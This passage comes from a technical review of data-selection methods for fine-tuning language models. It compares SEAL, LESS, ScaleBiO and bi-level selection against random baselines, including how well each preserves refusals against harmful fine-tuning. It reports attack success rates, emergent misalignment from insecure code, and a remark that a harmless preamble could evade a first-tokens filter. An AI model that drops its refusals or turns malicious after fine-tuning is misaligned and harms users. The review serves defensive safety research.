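| Random selection | 65.1 | 29.5 |
| TaskVary | 76.7 | 29.3 |
| Pharmacist | 61.6 | 25.9 |

Pharmacist matched the full dataset with about half the examples and reduced unsafe answers by about 3.5 points compared with random selection. The choice of source dataset made a difference of about 36 points, roughly ten times as much. After fine-tuning on clean maths data, a model trained on the best BeaverTails selection still gave unsafe answers to 55.7% of malicious requests, compared with 2.2% for the RepNoise-Refusal selection. A developer would therefore gain more by first comparing refusal datasets than by starting with one and trying to improve it.

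Learning the selection took 3.9 hours and cut ordinary refusal training from 3.0 hours to 1.3, so it would save time overall only after three or more runs. With T-Vaccine, a slower training method designed to resist harmful fine-tuning, the selection saved 4.2 hours per run, so it saved time overall from the first run.

### Keeping risky questions and rewriting the answers

Xiao and colleagues' method rewrites bad responses instead of discarding the questions, so the model can learn safe answers to risky questions. Every 500 steps, the current model answers a chosen 10% of the questions in the pool. Each new answer starts with a weight of 1, which rises or falls as further training makes the model more or less likely to produce that answer. An increase of 1 in the log-probability of the whole answer multiplies its weight by about 2.7, and a decrease of 1 divides it by the same factor. The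 answer's weight is then multiplied by the weight that the bi-level method gives to the question.

For safety, the best version chose the 10% again at each round. It rewrote the answers to the questions with the lowest weights at that point, which are the ones most likely to be unsafe. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on RedOrca with two target sets. One was the SlimOrca safe set that SEAL used, and the other came from human preference data on helpful and harmless responses. The table gives the loss on held-out examples from each target set.

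| Method | SlimOrca safe set | Preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Random selection | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| LESS | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| DSIR | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Direct mixing, equal weight | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Bi-level selection | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| With new answers to a fixed 10% | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| With new answers to the lowest-ranked 10% | 0.82 | 0.43 |

Direct mixing means training on the pool and the target set together at a fixed ratio, with no selection. It is the most informative baseline because the bi-level algorithm also trains on the target set. However, direct mixing gave the target set half the weight in the loss, while the bi-level method, if its data weights average 1, gave it 90% in the first pass, 80% in the second and 70% in the third. That difference alone should give the bi-level method a lower loss on examples similar to the target set. The additional improvement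 from rewriting is more persuasive, because rewriting used the same weighting schedule.

The loss on the selected RedOrca data also fell, from 1.25 with bi-level selection to 1.02 with rewriting of the lowest-ranked answers. Xiao and colleagues interpret this as better data quality. If that data includes the new answers, part of the fall would occur regardless of quality, since a model usually predicts its own writing well. The main safety results are losses and scores on general question answering, not rates of refusing harmful requests, so the experiment does not show whether rewriting makes a model safer in use.

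If fine-tuning has already weakened the current model's refusals, the model may also replace one unsafe answer with another and then be trained on the new one. The target set should counteract this, but a developer would be wise to check a sample of the new answers.

### Adding safety examples

Federico Bianchi and colleagues found in 2024 that adding a few safety examples to ordinary instruction data makes the fine-tuned model much safer. This method, SafeInstr, needs no learned weights and hardly lengthens training. Shen and colleagues compared it with SEAL, adding roughly 2,200 to 3,400 safety examples, or 2% to 3% of the pool's size. On HEx-PHI, SafeInstr came within five points of SEAL for Llama and was slightly ahead for Merlinite, although SEAL led by 12 points on HH for Merlinite. SafeInstr gave no benefit for Pythia.

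Combining SEAL with SafeInstr gave the highest HEx-PHI score for both larger models. The eight-point gain over SEAL alone for Llama suggests that removing bad examples and adding good ones improve safety in partly different ways. Even a perfect filter leaves harmless data that can weaken refusals, while safety examples reinforce refusals throughout training.

The balance between safety data and task data can matter more than the method used to select them. The medical researchers combined their clinician-reviewed examples with the S-BDS selection and varied how often training drew from this safety data rather than from 50,000 unscreened examples. For Llama, the share of safe responses rose from 38.0% with no safety data to 55.6% at an even split and 74.7% with only safety data. This rise of about 37 points is far larger than any difference between selection methods in the earlier test. Medical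 performance was highest at the even split.

Zhang and colleagues repair a model's safety after fine-tuning by training it on safety data, and find that one example can be enough. They choose the example from refusals to 256 harmful requests by solving a bi-level problem. The inner problem trains the fine-tuned model on the selected data. The outer loss keeps the resulting model's predictions close to the original model's on harmful requests and to the fine-tuned model's on the new task. The selected example is a short refusal to explain how to bypass security checks, and they train the model on it for ten passes.

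For Llama 3.1, this brought the attack success rate to zero after every kind of fine-tuning tested, including runs with 100 harmful examples. Rates for Mistral and Qwen fell to or below their original levels. Accuracy on the new tasks changed by at most 0.3 points. The researchers found that the gradients of refusals lie mostly along a few directions, so different refusals change the model in much the same way, which may explain these results.

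If so, careful selection should hardly matter, and the results support this. On a Llama 2 model damaged by 100 harmful examples, each of three general refusals reduced the attack success rate from 95.2% to 0.3% or less. Refusals about particular harms reduced it to between 0.6% and 16.4%. A developer could probably write a suitable general refusal without solving a bi-level problem. Training repeatedly on a refusal might also make the model reject harmless requests that sound suspicious, but the main tests did not measure this.

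### Matching gradients and representations

Some filters directly flag data that resembles harmful examples. They need both safe and harmful reference examples but no outer optimisation problem. *DataShield* (2026) groups these filters by whether they use gradients or a model's internal representations, and places SEAL in a third group that uses losses.

Bidirectional anchoring, the gradient method that He and colleagues introduced, compares each training example with a set of harmful answers and a set of safe ones. An example's score is its gradient similarity to the harmful set minus its similarity to the safe set, and a developer then removes the highest-scoring examples. Two examples may have similar gradients merely because they share a topic or format, and the subtraction helps correct for this. An example with a similarity of 0.30 to the harmful set and 0.28 to the safe set scores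 only 0.02.

Li and colleagues tested a version that uses only the first ten tokens of each response, because longer responses make gradient comparisons less reliable. These tokens are a sensible place to look because refusals usually begin there, but an attacker could avoid detection by putting a harmless introduction before dangerous instructions. In tests on programming, medical and maths data, models fine-tuned on the selected data gave highly harmful answers 22.8% of the time on average, the same as with random selection.

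LARF uses representations, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes text. To find the layer that most affects refusals, Li and colleagues strengthen and weaken each layer slightly and count how many borderline requests the model refuses. For the Llama models, this was the thirteenth layer. Li and colleagues then average that layer's representations of safe refusals and, separately, of harmful answers to the same requests. An example's score is its cosine similarity to the harmful average minus its cosine similarity to the safe one.

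To check the ranking, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on the 1,000 Alpaca examples that each method ranked as most damaging. The attack success rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, was 39.0% for LARF's choices, 13.0% for SEAL's, 12.5% for bidirectional anchoring's and 18.5% for random ones. LARF found unusually damaging examples, while the other two methods did no better than chance. On the older Llama 3, however, bidirectional anchoring nearly matched LARF, with 35.0% against 35.5%.

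LARF needs only forward passes. It scored Alpaca in half an hour on one A100 processor, while SEAL took six hours on eight A100s and bidirectional anchoring took three hours on four. *DataShield* criticises representation methods for needing extensive tests to find the right layer, although a developer has to run these tests only once for each model.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) applies a gradient-based method, SimpleLoRIF, to emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on insecure code also starts to behave harmfully in unrelated conversations. The gradients of the insecure code partly matched those of the unrelated harmful behaviour. The best AUC from using this match to identify the insecure code was 0.865, meaning that a randomly chosen insecure example outranked a comparison example 86.5% of the time. The researchers also examined harmless-looking data that the filter removed,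 and identified failed tool calls and very direct responses as possible causes of weaker safety.

### Screening with persona vectors

In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which replace the reference examples with a description of an unwanted trait, such as malice, flattery or a tendency to make things up. To find the vector, they instruct the model to display the trait in one set of responses and avoid it in another. The vector is the difference between the model's average internal representations in the two sets, and it gives a direction associated with the trait.

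To screen a training example, the method measures how far the representation of its response lies along this direction, then subtracts the same measurement for the response the model would have written itself. If a training response measures 3.0 for malice and the model's own response measures 0.5, the difference of 2.5 suggests that training on the example would make the model more malicious. If the prompt asks for a villain's speech, both responses might measure about 3.0, and the example would pass.

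In Chen, Arditi and colleagues' experiments, this difference predicted how much a trait would strengthen after fine-tuning, both for whole datasets and for individual examples. Among real conversations, it also identified damaging examples that a filter based on a language model's judgement had missed. Screening needs no fine-tuning run, but the model has to write its own answer to every prompt, which takes much longer than reading an existing one.

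A developer also has to specify each trait in advance. Malice is an obvious choice, but the damage from lists and maths problems may be that the model refuses less often, with no change in its character. A vector for malice could miss this. A target set of refusals would measure the drop in refusals directly, provided the set contains none of the data that causes it.

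## How the methods compare on the same tasks

Outside safety, researchers have tested bi-level selection on general fine-tuning tasks, such as answering exam questions and solving maths problems. It came first in the three main comparisons, all run by the methods' developers. Only one of these included direct mixing, which achieved most of the same gain. Several larger studies, however, find that random selection is hard to beat.

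### Metagradient descent against LESS

Engstrom and colleagues used the same pool as LESS, about 270,000 instruction examples from four datasets, to fine-tune Gemma-2B. They selected data separately for BBH, a set of 23 hard reasoning tasks, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | BBH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 35.2 | 41.2 |
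| LESS | 35.2 | 41.8 |
| Metagradient descent | 36.7 | 42.5 |

The BBH test has 920 questions, so a lead of 1.5 points is about 14 questions, and each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points. MMLU gives better evidence because it has 18,721 questions. If the errors are independent, metagradient descent's lead on MMLU is about 2.5 standard errors over training on the whole pool and about 1.5 standard errors over LESS. These estimates leave out any variation between training runs.

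The design favoured metagradient descent in some ways. The method had one target example for each BBH task or MMLU subject, plus 46 validation examples for BBH and 228 for MMLU. The researchers used the validation examples to choose the best data set from several updates and settings. For LESS, they used a single selection and tuned only the training settings. The LESS team had made that selection, LESS-T, with Llama-2-7B, whereas metagradient descent chose data for Gemma itself.

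Engstrom and colleagues dropped TyDi QA, a multilingual question-answering test in the original LESS study, because it had too few examples for both selection and validation. LESS has done well on it in later work. They also did not compare metagradient descent with random selection or direct mixing, either of which would have taken far less computation.

### ScaleBiO on instructions and maths

Pan and colleagues tested ScaleBiO on a larger scale. For instruction following, they chose 10,000 of the 4.2 million training examples in 18 sources. They tested on MT-Bench, in which a model answers 80 two-part questions and GPT-4o scores the answers from 0 to 10. For maths, they chose 20,000 of the 2.4 million examples in ten sources and measured accuracy on GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). RHO-LOSS is the excess-loss method for whole examples.

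| Test and model | Equal weights | LESS | RHO-LOSS | ScaleBiO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, Llama-3-8B | 6.11 | 6.06 | 6.89 | 7.12 |
| MT-Bench, Qwen-2-7B | 6.66 | 7.18 | 7.34 | 7.76 |
| MT-Bench, Gemma-2-9B | 5.31 | 7.20 | 7.38 | 7.51 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | 53.6 | 52.5 | 53.8 | 56.2 |
| GSM8K, Qwen-2-7B | 65.0 | 71.6 | 70.7 | 74.1 |
| GSM8K, Gemma-2-9B | 56.3 | 57.9 | 56.9 | 59.4 |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 14.2 | 14.0 | 13.6 | 15.1 |
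| MATH, Qwen-2-7B | 36.7 | 38.9 | 38.8 | 41.7 |
| MATH, Gemma-2-9B | 24.8 | 28.3 | 25.0 | 30.0 |

Many of ScaleBiO's leads are small. On GSM8K, it is 1.5 to 2.5 points ahead of the best alternative, and each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points. But ScaleBiO came first in all nine rows, which is unlikely to be luck. The baselines could also use the target examples, so access to trusted data does not obviously explain the difference.

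With the larger Qwen-2.5-32B, accuracy rose from 78.1% with equal weights to 87.1% on GSM8K, and from 54.0% to 59.8% on MATH. Equal weighting was the only baseline because LESS and RHO-LOSS ran out of memory. The researchers could still have tried using a smaller model to select data with LESS, since such selections often transfer to larger models. Weights learned on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model raised the 70-billion-parameter version's MT-Bench score from 7.85 to 8.05.

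Equal weighting was a weak baseline in the instruction test because Pan and colleagues included nine translations of Alpaca as irrelevant sources, and equal weighting drew half its examples from them. A developer could have removed the translations by hand. The target set was also very close to the test, because GPT-4 wrote it from prompts that each contained an MT-Bench example.

For Gemma, the three highest learned weights went to the Portuguese, Korean and Italian translations, which together received 46% of the total weight, compared with 17% under equal weighting. Yet the score rose from 5.31 to 7.51, so removing irrelevant data cannot be the main explanation. Pan and colleagues suggest that models need different data because their pre-training differed.

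The maths weights are odd in a different way. For Qwen-2-7B, the top three of the ten sources had weights of 0.132, 0.125 and 0.102, so the other seven had at most 0.102 each. The ScaleBiO mixture could therefore differ from an equal one in at most about 7% of its examples. A nine-point gain in GSM8K accuracy is surprising for such a small change. The particular examples drawn from each source, or differences in training, may account for part of the gain. Repeated runs with fresh samples would help separate these effects.

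Pan and colleagues also fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and tested it on recent competition problems. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model solved ten with ScaleBiO, nine with RHO-LOSS and eight with either LESS or equal weights. When they took the most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem, the model solved ten with each of the four methods.

Masiha, Shen and colleagues (2026) later tested ScaleBiO as a baseline for their own bi-level method in *Select-then-differentiate*. Their method addresses the problem that many trained models may fit the same weighted data equally well. It samples several such models, keeps the one with the lowest target loss and computes the outer gradient at that model. With equal LoRA training budgets, it had the best GSM8K and MATH scores for all four models that Pan and colleagues had used for maths, including the 32-billion-parameter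 one. This supports bi-level weighting of data sources, but the result comes from the method's developers.

### Comparing bi-level selection with direct mixing

Besides the safety tests, Xiao and colleagues compared methods on general data. The pool was a cleaned version of Alpaca, and the target set came from OpenOrca, which has more complex questions and worked reasoning. The table gives the loss on held-out OpenOrca examples, averaged over four runs, and the running time for Llama on one H100 processor.

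| Method | Loss, Pythia-1B | Loss, Llama-3-8B | Hours, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 1.55 | 0.94 | |
| Whole pool | 1.56 | 0.92 | |
| DSIR | 1.52 | 0.92 | 11.23 |
| LESS | 1.54 | 0.88 | 28.75 |
| Direct mixing, equal weight | 1.41 | 0.84 | 10.53 |
| Bi-level selection | 1.38 | 0.80 | 11.75 |
| With one new answer to 10% of questions | 1.34 | 0.78 | 13.78 |
| With five new answers to 10% of questions | 1.32 | 0.76 | 30.46 |

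As in the safety tests, direct mixing is the fairest comparison, because it also trains the model on the target set. Xiao and colleagues describe LESS and DSIR as using the target set only to choose data from the pool. Random selection does not use it at all.

For Llama, direct mixing lowered the loss by 0.08 compared with training on the whole pool, and bi-level selection lowered it by another 0.04. Direct mixing, which involves no selection, therefore achieved two-thirds of the improvement for Llama, and it achieved five-sixths for Pythia. The remaining gap between the two methods is several times larger than the variation between runs, so it is probably real, but learned data weights may not be the only cause. As in the safety tests, bi-level selection may have given the target set more than half the weight, and the researchers did not test direct mixing at such a ratio.

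Xiao and colleagues also report the loss on the Alpaca data, where LESS did better than bi-level selection for Pythia (1.49 against 1.54) and about equally well for Llama (0.892 against 0.893). These numbers are harder to interpret because they evaluated each method on the data it had selected, so a method can get a low loss by selecting easy examples.

Bi-level selection does better on running time. It took only 12% longer than direct mixing, because it used the one-copy shortcut and learned the weights while training the model. LESS took almost two and a half times as long as bi-level selection. This difference would shrink if a developer reused the LESS gradients for several targets, or if bi-level selection needed a second copy and a final retraining run.

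### The mixing theorem

Xiao and colleagues prove that bi-level selection reaches a lower target loss than direct mixing if the pool has too much weight in the mixture. Let $L_{\text{pool}}$ be the average loss on the pool, and let $\rho$ be the pool's share of the weight. Direct mixing then minimises

$$\rho \, L_{\text{pool}}(\theta) + (1-\rho) \, L_{\text{target}}(\theta).$$

The theorem assumes interpolation, meaning that some model has zero loss on every pool example. It also assumes that no model minimises loss on both the pool and the target set, but that some model with the lowest target loss has zero loss on at least one pool example.

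The threshold depends on two gaps. Let $\Delta_{\text{pool}}$ be the lowest pool loss among the models that are best on the target set, and let $\Delta_{\text{target}}$ be the smallest rise in target loss, above its minimum, among the models that fit the whole pool. Bi-level selection has a lower target loss whenever

$$\rho > \rho_c = \frac{\Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{pool}} + \Delta_{\text{target}}}.$$

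For example, suppose $\Delta_{\text{pool}} = 0.3$ and $\Delta_{\text{target}} = 0.1$, which gives a threshold of 0.25. With equal mixing, the pool errors of a model that is best on the target set add at least $0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$ to the mixed loss. The extra target loss of a model that fits the pool adds only $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$. The second model therefore has the lower mixed loss, so the solution to direct mixing cannot be best on the target set. Bi-level selection avoids this conflict by giving zero weight to the pool examples that cause it.

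In the two-example problem, the result of direct mixing depends heavily on the mixing ratio. The problem violates interpolation, but the result is still easy to calculate. If A and B have equal weights and the pool has weight $\rho$ in the mixture, training ends at $t = 0.6(1-\rho)$ and the target loss is $0.18\rho^2$. The loss is 0.18 for the pool alone, 0.045 for equal mixing and about 0.002 when the pool has a tenth of the weight. Bi-level selection reaches zero, but a developer who tried a few mixing ratios would come close.

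Under the theorem's assumptions, bi-level selection reaches zero target loss, the lowest possible, but so would training on the target set alone. The practical reason for using a pool is that a model trained on a few trusted examples may do badly on new ones, and the theorem does not cover performance on new examples.

Xiao and colleagues also prove that gradient steps can get close to the best bi-level solution in finite time for a one-layer transformer, which is much smaller than a typical language model. The proof requires the vocabulary to be at least as large as the number of examples times the response length. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so even for a one-layer model with that vocabulary, the proof would cover only about 640 examples with 200-token responses.

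### Random selection at scale

Random selection takes almost no computation, and several studies have found it surprisingly effective. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) used several published methods to choose 10,000 examples from large, varied instruction datasets and compared each method's selection with five random samples. No method consistently beat random selection by more than one percentage point on average.

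The study also reports that no method was significantly better than random selection, with every p-value above 0.05. The small size of the gains is more informative than this result, because the test may have been unable to reach significance. If it compared one score for each method with five from random selection, the smallest possible one-sided p-value would be one in six, even for a method that beat all five.

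*Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) compared random selection with five methods that rank examples by difficulty. Random selection was consistently competitive and often the best. Performance levelled off by the time the training set contained half the data, which suggests that many examples in these datasets were redundant.

Selection can still help. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) found that random selection beat all but two of the methods tested, but RDS+ beat random selection at every size. RDS+ compares a language model's embeddings of the candidate examples with its embeddings of the target examples. A model trained on 326,000 examples chosen by RDS+, about 6% of a pool of several million, scored 50.8, against 50.9 for a model trained on the whole pool. With more than a million examples, RDS+ gave better results than the whole pool.

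*H-MSAE* (2026) reports gains without a target set. It combines a quality score with coverage of many concepts to select 50,000 of the 939,000 examples in the Tulu 3 instruction collection. Training on this selection beat training on a random sample or the full collection at three model sizes. Its advantage over other selection methods was clearer in subjective evaluations than on objective tests.

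*LESSER* (2026) introduces a version of LESS that uses gradients only from a model's output layer. It also compares LESS, RDS+ and random selection, with each method choosing 10,000 examples. The table gives the difference from random selection in percentage points. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and Codex is a programming test.

| Test | LESS, Llama-3.2-3B | RDS+, Llama-3.2-3B | LESS, Llama-2-7B | RDS+, Llama-2-7B |
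|---|---|---|---|---|
| TyDi QA | +3.6 | −3.3 | +1.5 | −1.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K | +1.5 | +4.4 | +5.3 | +6.9 |
| Codex | 0.0 | +1.8 | −4.0 | −0.9 |
| BBH | +0.5 | +0.8 | +1.6 | +1.2 |

Both methods beat random selection by about one point on average, but the results varied widely between tasks. RDS+ did best on school maths and was worse than random selection on multilingual questions. LESS beat random selection by 1.5 to 3.6 points for all four models in the study on TyDi QA, the test missing from the comparison with metagradient descent. Neither method made much difference on the knowledge questions of MMLU-Pro.

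Nayak and colleagues likewise found that no method was always best. Gradients combined with round-robin selection often had the best average when the selected set was small, but the advantage shrank as the set grew. They also criticise earlier work for using very different selection sizes and for often leaving out the model's score before fine-tuning. Without that score, a reader cannot tell whether the selected data improved the model or just harmed it less than other data would have.

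### Shared benchmarks

Liang and colleagues ran several methods in one software framework, with the same data, hardware and random seeds. They fine-tuned models on 100,000 instruction examples and measured accuracy on MMLU. Mistral-7B reached 45.2% with a version of LESS that updates its selection during training, compared with 39.4% with ordinary training on all the data. For Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 45.0% and 31.9%, and a method that reweighted examples by their losses reached 45.3%.

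These gains are much larger than those in other studies, perhaps partly because fine-tuning lowered accuracy and the better methods limited the loss. Mistral AI reported 60.1% on MMLU for the original Mistral-7B in 2023. The gap between that score and the fine-tuned models' scores suggests this explanation, but test procedures vary, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

The results for Qwen3-14B are easier to interpret because they include the original model's scores. Its MMLU accuracy was 68.3% before fine-tuning and 69.5% after fine-tuning on randomly selected data. Loss-based reweighting raised it to 72.2%, and TSDS, which matches the selected data to a target set using embeddings, raised it to 72.1%. On a set of 500 competition maths problems, random selection left accuracy unchanged at 58.8%, while TSDS raised it to 64.4%.

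Liang and colleagues also compared their implementation of LESS with the original. When each selected 5% of the data for Llama-2-7B, accuracy was 38.4% with their version and 34.9% with the original. This 3.5-point gap is larger than most of the reported differences between methods. So when researchers reimplement a rival method and their own scores higher, the difference could come from the code.

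The benchmark does not include a bi-level method for selecting fine-tuning data. The most useful missing experiment would compare bi-level selection, LESS, random selection and well-tuned direct mixing on the same pools, giving each method equal access to the target examples.

### Whether selection repays its computation

A method that gives a better model may still be a poor use of a fixed computing budget. In *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, Yin and Rush (2024) counted the computation used for selection and training across several tasks, model sizes and budgets. They found that many powerful selection methods were almost never the best choice, because methods that needed less computation left more of the budget for training. Perplexity methods made the best use of computation only when the model being trained was about five times as large as the model selecting the data. For gradient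 methods, it had to be about ten times as large.

LESS shows why the selecting model should be small. If it is the same size as the final model, the warm-up, gradients and final training together take about 4.4 times the computation of one training pass over the whole pool. If it is a tenth of the final model's size, they take about 0.6 times that computation.

ScaleBiO also takes far more computation to choose the data than to train on it. In the instruction experiment, it ran each of two model copies through 54,000 examples three times, for a total of 324,000 example passes. The final model trained once on 10,000 examples, so learning the weights took about 32 times as many example passes, not counting the target data or the search for a good step size. Block updates reduce the computation in each pass, but equal weighting would still be a stronger baseline if the same total computation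 were used to train on more data.

Selection is easier to justify for large training runs. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, the extra computation for RDS+ was worthwhile only when it selected about 326,000 examples or more. Wu also finds that, across the literature, more principled methods often select better data but need more computation.

Even a developer with plenty of processors may need to select data to remove rare harmful examples, which random selection cannot do.

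The table compares the main options for fine-tuning, with costs and results from different experiments.

| Method | What it needs | Cost | Best evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | Only the pool | Almost none | Published methods did not consistently beat it by more than a point when choosing 10,000 examples | Keeps the pool's share of bad data |
| Direct mixing | Target examples to train on | One training run per ratio | Loss of 0.84 on OpenOrca, against 0.92 for the whole pool | Few studies include it or tune the ratio |
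| RDS+ | Target examples and embeddings | One forward pass per pool example | Nearly matched a pool of several million examples using 6% of it | Worse than random selection on some tasks |
| LESS | Target examples and gradients at several checkpoints | About four training passes over the pool | Beat random selection in eight of ten Llama comparisons | Average gain of only about one point |
| Excess loss with a moving reference | Target set and a reference model | 11% to 25% more time than a fixed reference | Two to four points better than a fixed reference in *BLADE* | Evidence comes from continued pre-training |
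| Bi-level selection with one model copy | Target set and a weight for each example | 12% more time than direct mixing | Loss of 0.80, against 0.84 for direct mixing | Compared with only one mixing ratio |
| ScaleBiO | Target set and two model copies | About 32 times as many example passes as the final training | First in nine comparisons on three models | Learned weights do not clearly explain the gains |
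| Metagradient descent | Target and validation sets, and a smooth training recipe | A new training run and replay for each update | 1.3 points better than the whole pool on MMLU | Small lead over LESS, with no random or mixing baseline |

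## How a selection goes wrong and how to check it

A selection can lower the target loss and still produce a worse model than random data would. The problem may be in the target set, the outer loss, the inner training, the learned weights or the proxy model.

### Overfitting the target set

To select data for Gemma-2B, Engstrom and colleagues adjusted 270,679 counts to lower the loss on 57 target questions for MMLU and 23 for BBH. The loss on separate validation questions also fell, but the gap between the two losses widened as the updates went on, which is the usual sign of overfitting.

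Chance alone can make useless examples look helpful. Suppose no example in a pool has any real effect on the task, but the measured effect on a single target question varies at random with a standard deviation of 1. The average effect over 23 questions would have a standard deviation of 0.21. The top 5% of the pool would appear to help by 0.43 on average, but this apparent benefit would disappear on new questions. Using four times as many target questions would only halve it.

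Engstrom and colleagues used a random half of the target questions in each update for BBH, and a random quarter for MMLU, so that no question influenced every update. From each run they kept the three updates with the lowest validation loss, then chose among these by accuracy on all the target and validation questions together, because they considered the validation set too small to rely on alone. BBH had only 69 target and validation questions in total, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 6 points, which is small enough to reject a bad candidate but too large to separate two good ones.

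Setting aside more questions for validation leaves fewer for the target set. A developer who can't collect more could learn fewer weights, such as one for each source, but the selection would be coarser.

### A target loss that misses the behaviour

A model can have a low loss on safe answers and still fail to refuse harmful requests, because the loss is averaged over all the tokens in a response. Suppose the target response is a 50-token refusal and the first token decides whether the model refuses. A model that gives the first token a probability of 0.1 and every later token 0.99 has an average loss of 0.056. A model that gives the first token 0.9 and every later token 0.94 has an average loss of 0.063. The outer loss is therefore lower for the model that refuses one request in ten than for the model that refuses nine in ten.

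Counting the first few tokens more heavily would help in this case, but not with requests that differ from those in the target set, such as the same request in another language or inside a story. The developer also needs to generate responses to varied requests and count the refusals, including refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Such a count has no useful derivative, so it can't directly replace the loss in a gradient method. Calian and colleagues used evolution strategies to try accuracy as the outer objective. These strategies change the scorer's parameters at random and estimate a gradient from the results. They don't need a derivative, but their estimates are noisy and take many trials.

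A mismatch can also appear in ordinary text. When Calian and colleagues filtered C4, the loss on held-out C4 fell slightly at all four model sizes, but the loss on Wikipedia rose from 3.20 to 3.22 for the 400-million-parameter model and from 2.95 to 2.97 for the billion-parameter one. These increases are small, but they show that better performance on the target may not carry over to similar text. Calian and colleagues also warn that if the target set underrepresents some groups of people, the scorer may learn to discard text about them.

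Broadening the target set does not reliably help. *BLISS* compares pre-training data selected with each of four target sets and with a mixture of all four. The best single set was LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, which raised average accuracy by 1.15 points over random selection. The mixture did worse than LAMBADA alone. A developer may therefore need to compare several target sets, using a test set that none of them resembles too closely.

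### Many solutions to the inner problem

A large model can fit the same weighted data in many ways, and the solution that training finds depends on where it starts and the path it takes. The outer gradient depends on these too, so the method can learn data weights that work only for the model it was training at the time.

When a method changes the data weights during training, a new model trained with only the final weights can do worse than the original model. Suppose a model has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, which both start at 0. Example C has the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$, example D has the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(b-1)^2$, and the target loss is their sum. If the method puts all the weight on C, trains the model, then moves all the weight to D and continues training, the model ends at $a = 1$ and $b = 1$, with a target loss of zero. A new model trained with the final weights learns only from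 D, so it ends at $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, with a target loss of 0.5.

A warm start continues from the current model after each change of weights, while a cold start returns to the original model each time. Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues measured the difference in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (2022), using a related problem in which the outer variables are the training images themselves. The method had to design one artificial image, with a label that could mix several digits, so that a simple classifier trained on it would recognise 10,000 real handwritten digits. The table gives accuracy on the real digits.

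| Training | One artificial image | Ten artificial images |
|---|---|---|
| Warm start | 90.8% | 97.5% |
| New model trained on the final warm-start images | 12.9% | 17.1% |
| Cold start | 30.7% | 89.1% |

With one image, the retrained classifier did little better than the roughly 10% expected from guessing. The warm-start classifier had learned from the whole sequence of images the method tried, and the last image contained only a little of that information. Vicol and colleagues conclude that warm starts let information about the target set leak into the model, so the model's loss on that set can make the outer solution look better than it is.

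This matters for methods such as ScaleBiO and SEAL, which learn weights during one training process and then use them to train a new model. The remedy is to judge the weights only by models retrained from the original starting point. Cold starts throughout would be safer, but they require a full training run for every update. Retraining does not always hurt, and Vicol and colleagues mention an earlier study that tuned regularisation settings, in which a retrained model did better than the one trained during tuning.

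When the inner problem has many solutions, the one with the lowest target loss can switch abruptly from one model to another as the data weights change. The outer loss has a kink at the switch, so it has no gradient there. Masiha and colleagues prove that the gradient exists if a single inner solution has the lowest target loss, even when many others fit the training data equally well, provided that the solutions form a smooth, connected set. Their method, select-then-differentiate, therefore picks the best of several candidate models before computing the gradient.

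A May 2026 test used the two GPT-2 problems from the ScaleBiO study. In the denoising problem, all the weight should go to the clean source. In the language problem, 60% of the target set is Chinese.

| Problem and method | Weight on clean or Chinese source | Validation loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising, equal weights | 0.500 | 2.571 | 2.610 |
| Denoising, ScaleBiO | 0.922 | 2.336 | 2.443 |
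| Denoising, one candidate | 0.930 | 2.427 | 2.454 |
| Denoising, several candidates | 0.962 | 2.403 | 2.437 |
| Languages, equal weights | 0.500 | 2.430 | 2.407 |
| Languages, ScaleBiO | 0.623 | 2.339 | 2.371 |
| Languages, one candidate | 0.540 | 2.327 | 2.307 |
| Languages, several candidates | 0.514 | 2.323 | 2.298 |

Choosing among several candidates lowered the test loss slightly compared with using one, by 0.017 in denoising and 0.009 in the language problem. ScaleBiO had the lowest validation loss in denoising but not the lowest test loss, and the gap between the two was about three times as large as for select-then-differentiate. A likely reason is that one of ScaleBiO's model copies trains directly on the target set.

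The language results are harder to attribute to the weights. Select-then-differentiate raised the Chinese share only from 0.500 to 0.514, yet the test loss fell by 0.109. Such a small change in the mixture is unlikely to have lowered the loss that much, so most of the gain probably came from differences in training. Training with equal weights under the same procedure would test this.

In the language model experiments, each candidate also took only one gradient step before one was chosen, so the candidates were probably close to one another. Exploring the solutions properly would take far more computation. One term in the error bound is $N^{-1/k}$, where $N$ is the number of candidates and $k$ is the number of independent directions in which the model can move without changing its training loss. Halving that term takes $2^k$ times as many candidates, or about a thousand times as many for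 $k = 10$. Choosing candidates by target loss also gives the method another way to overfit the target set, and ordinary fine-tuning on the selected data does not include this step.

### Weights that collapse onto a few examples

Softmax weights can concentrate on a few examples during training. With plain gradient descent, each example's logit, the number that softmax converts into a weight, changes at a rate proportional to that weight. If two equally useful examples have weights of 0.02 and 0.001, the logit of the first rises 20 times as fast. An early lead gained by luck can therefore grow.

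The effective sample size is a quick way to detect when a few examples hold much of the weight. If five examples in a pool of 100 split half the weight equally and the other 95 split the rest equally, the effective sample size is about 19. However, this measure treats near-copies as different examples. A thousand paraphrases of one question with equal weights have an effective sample size of 1,000, so the developer should also group similar texts and add up the weight of each group.

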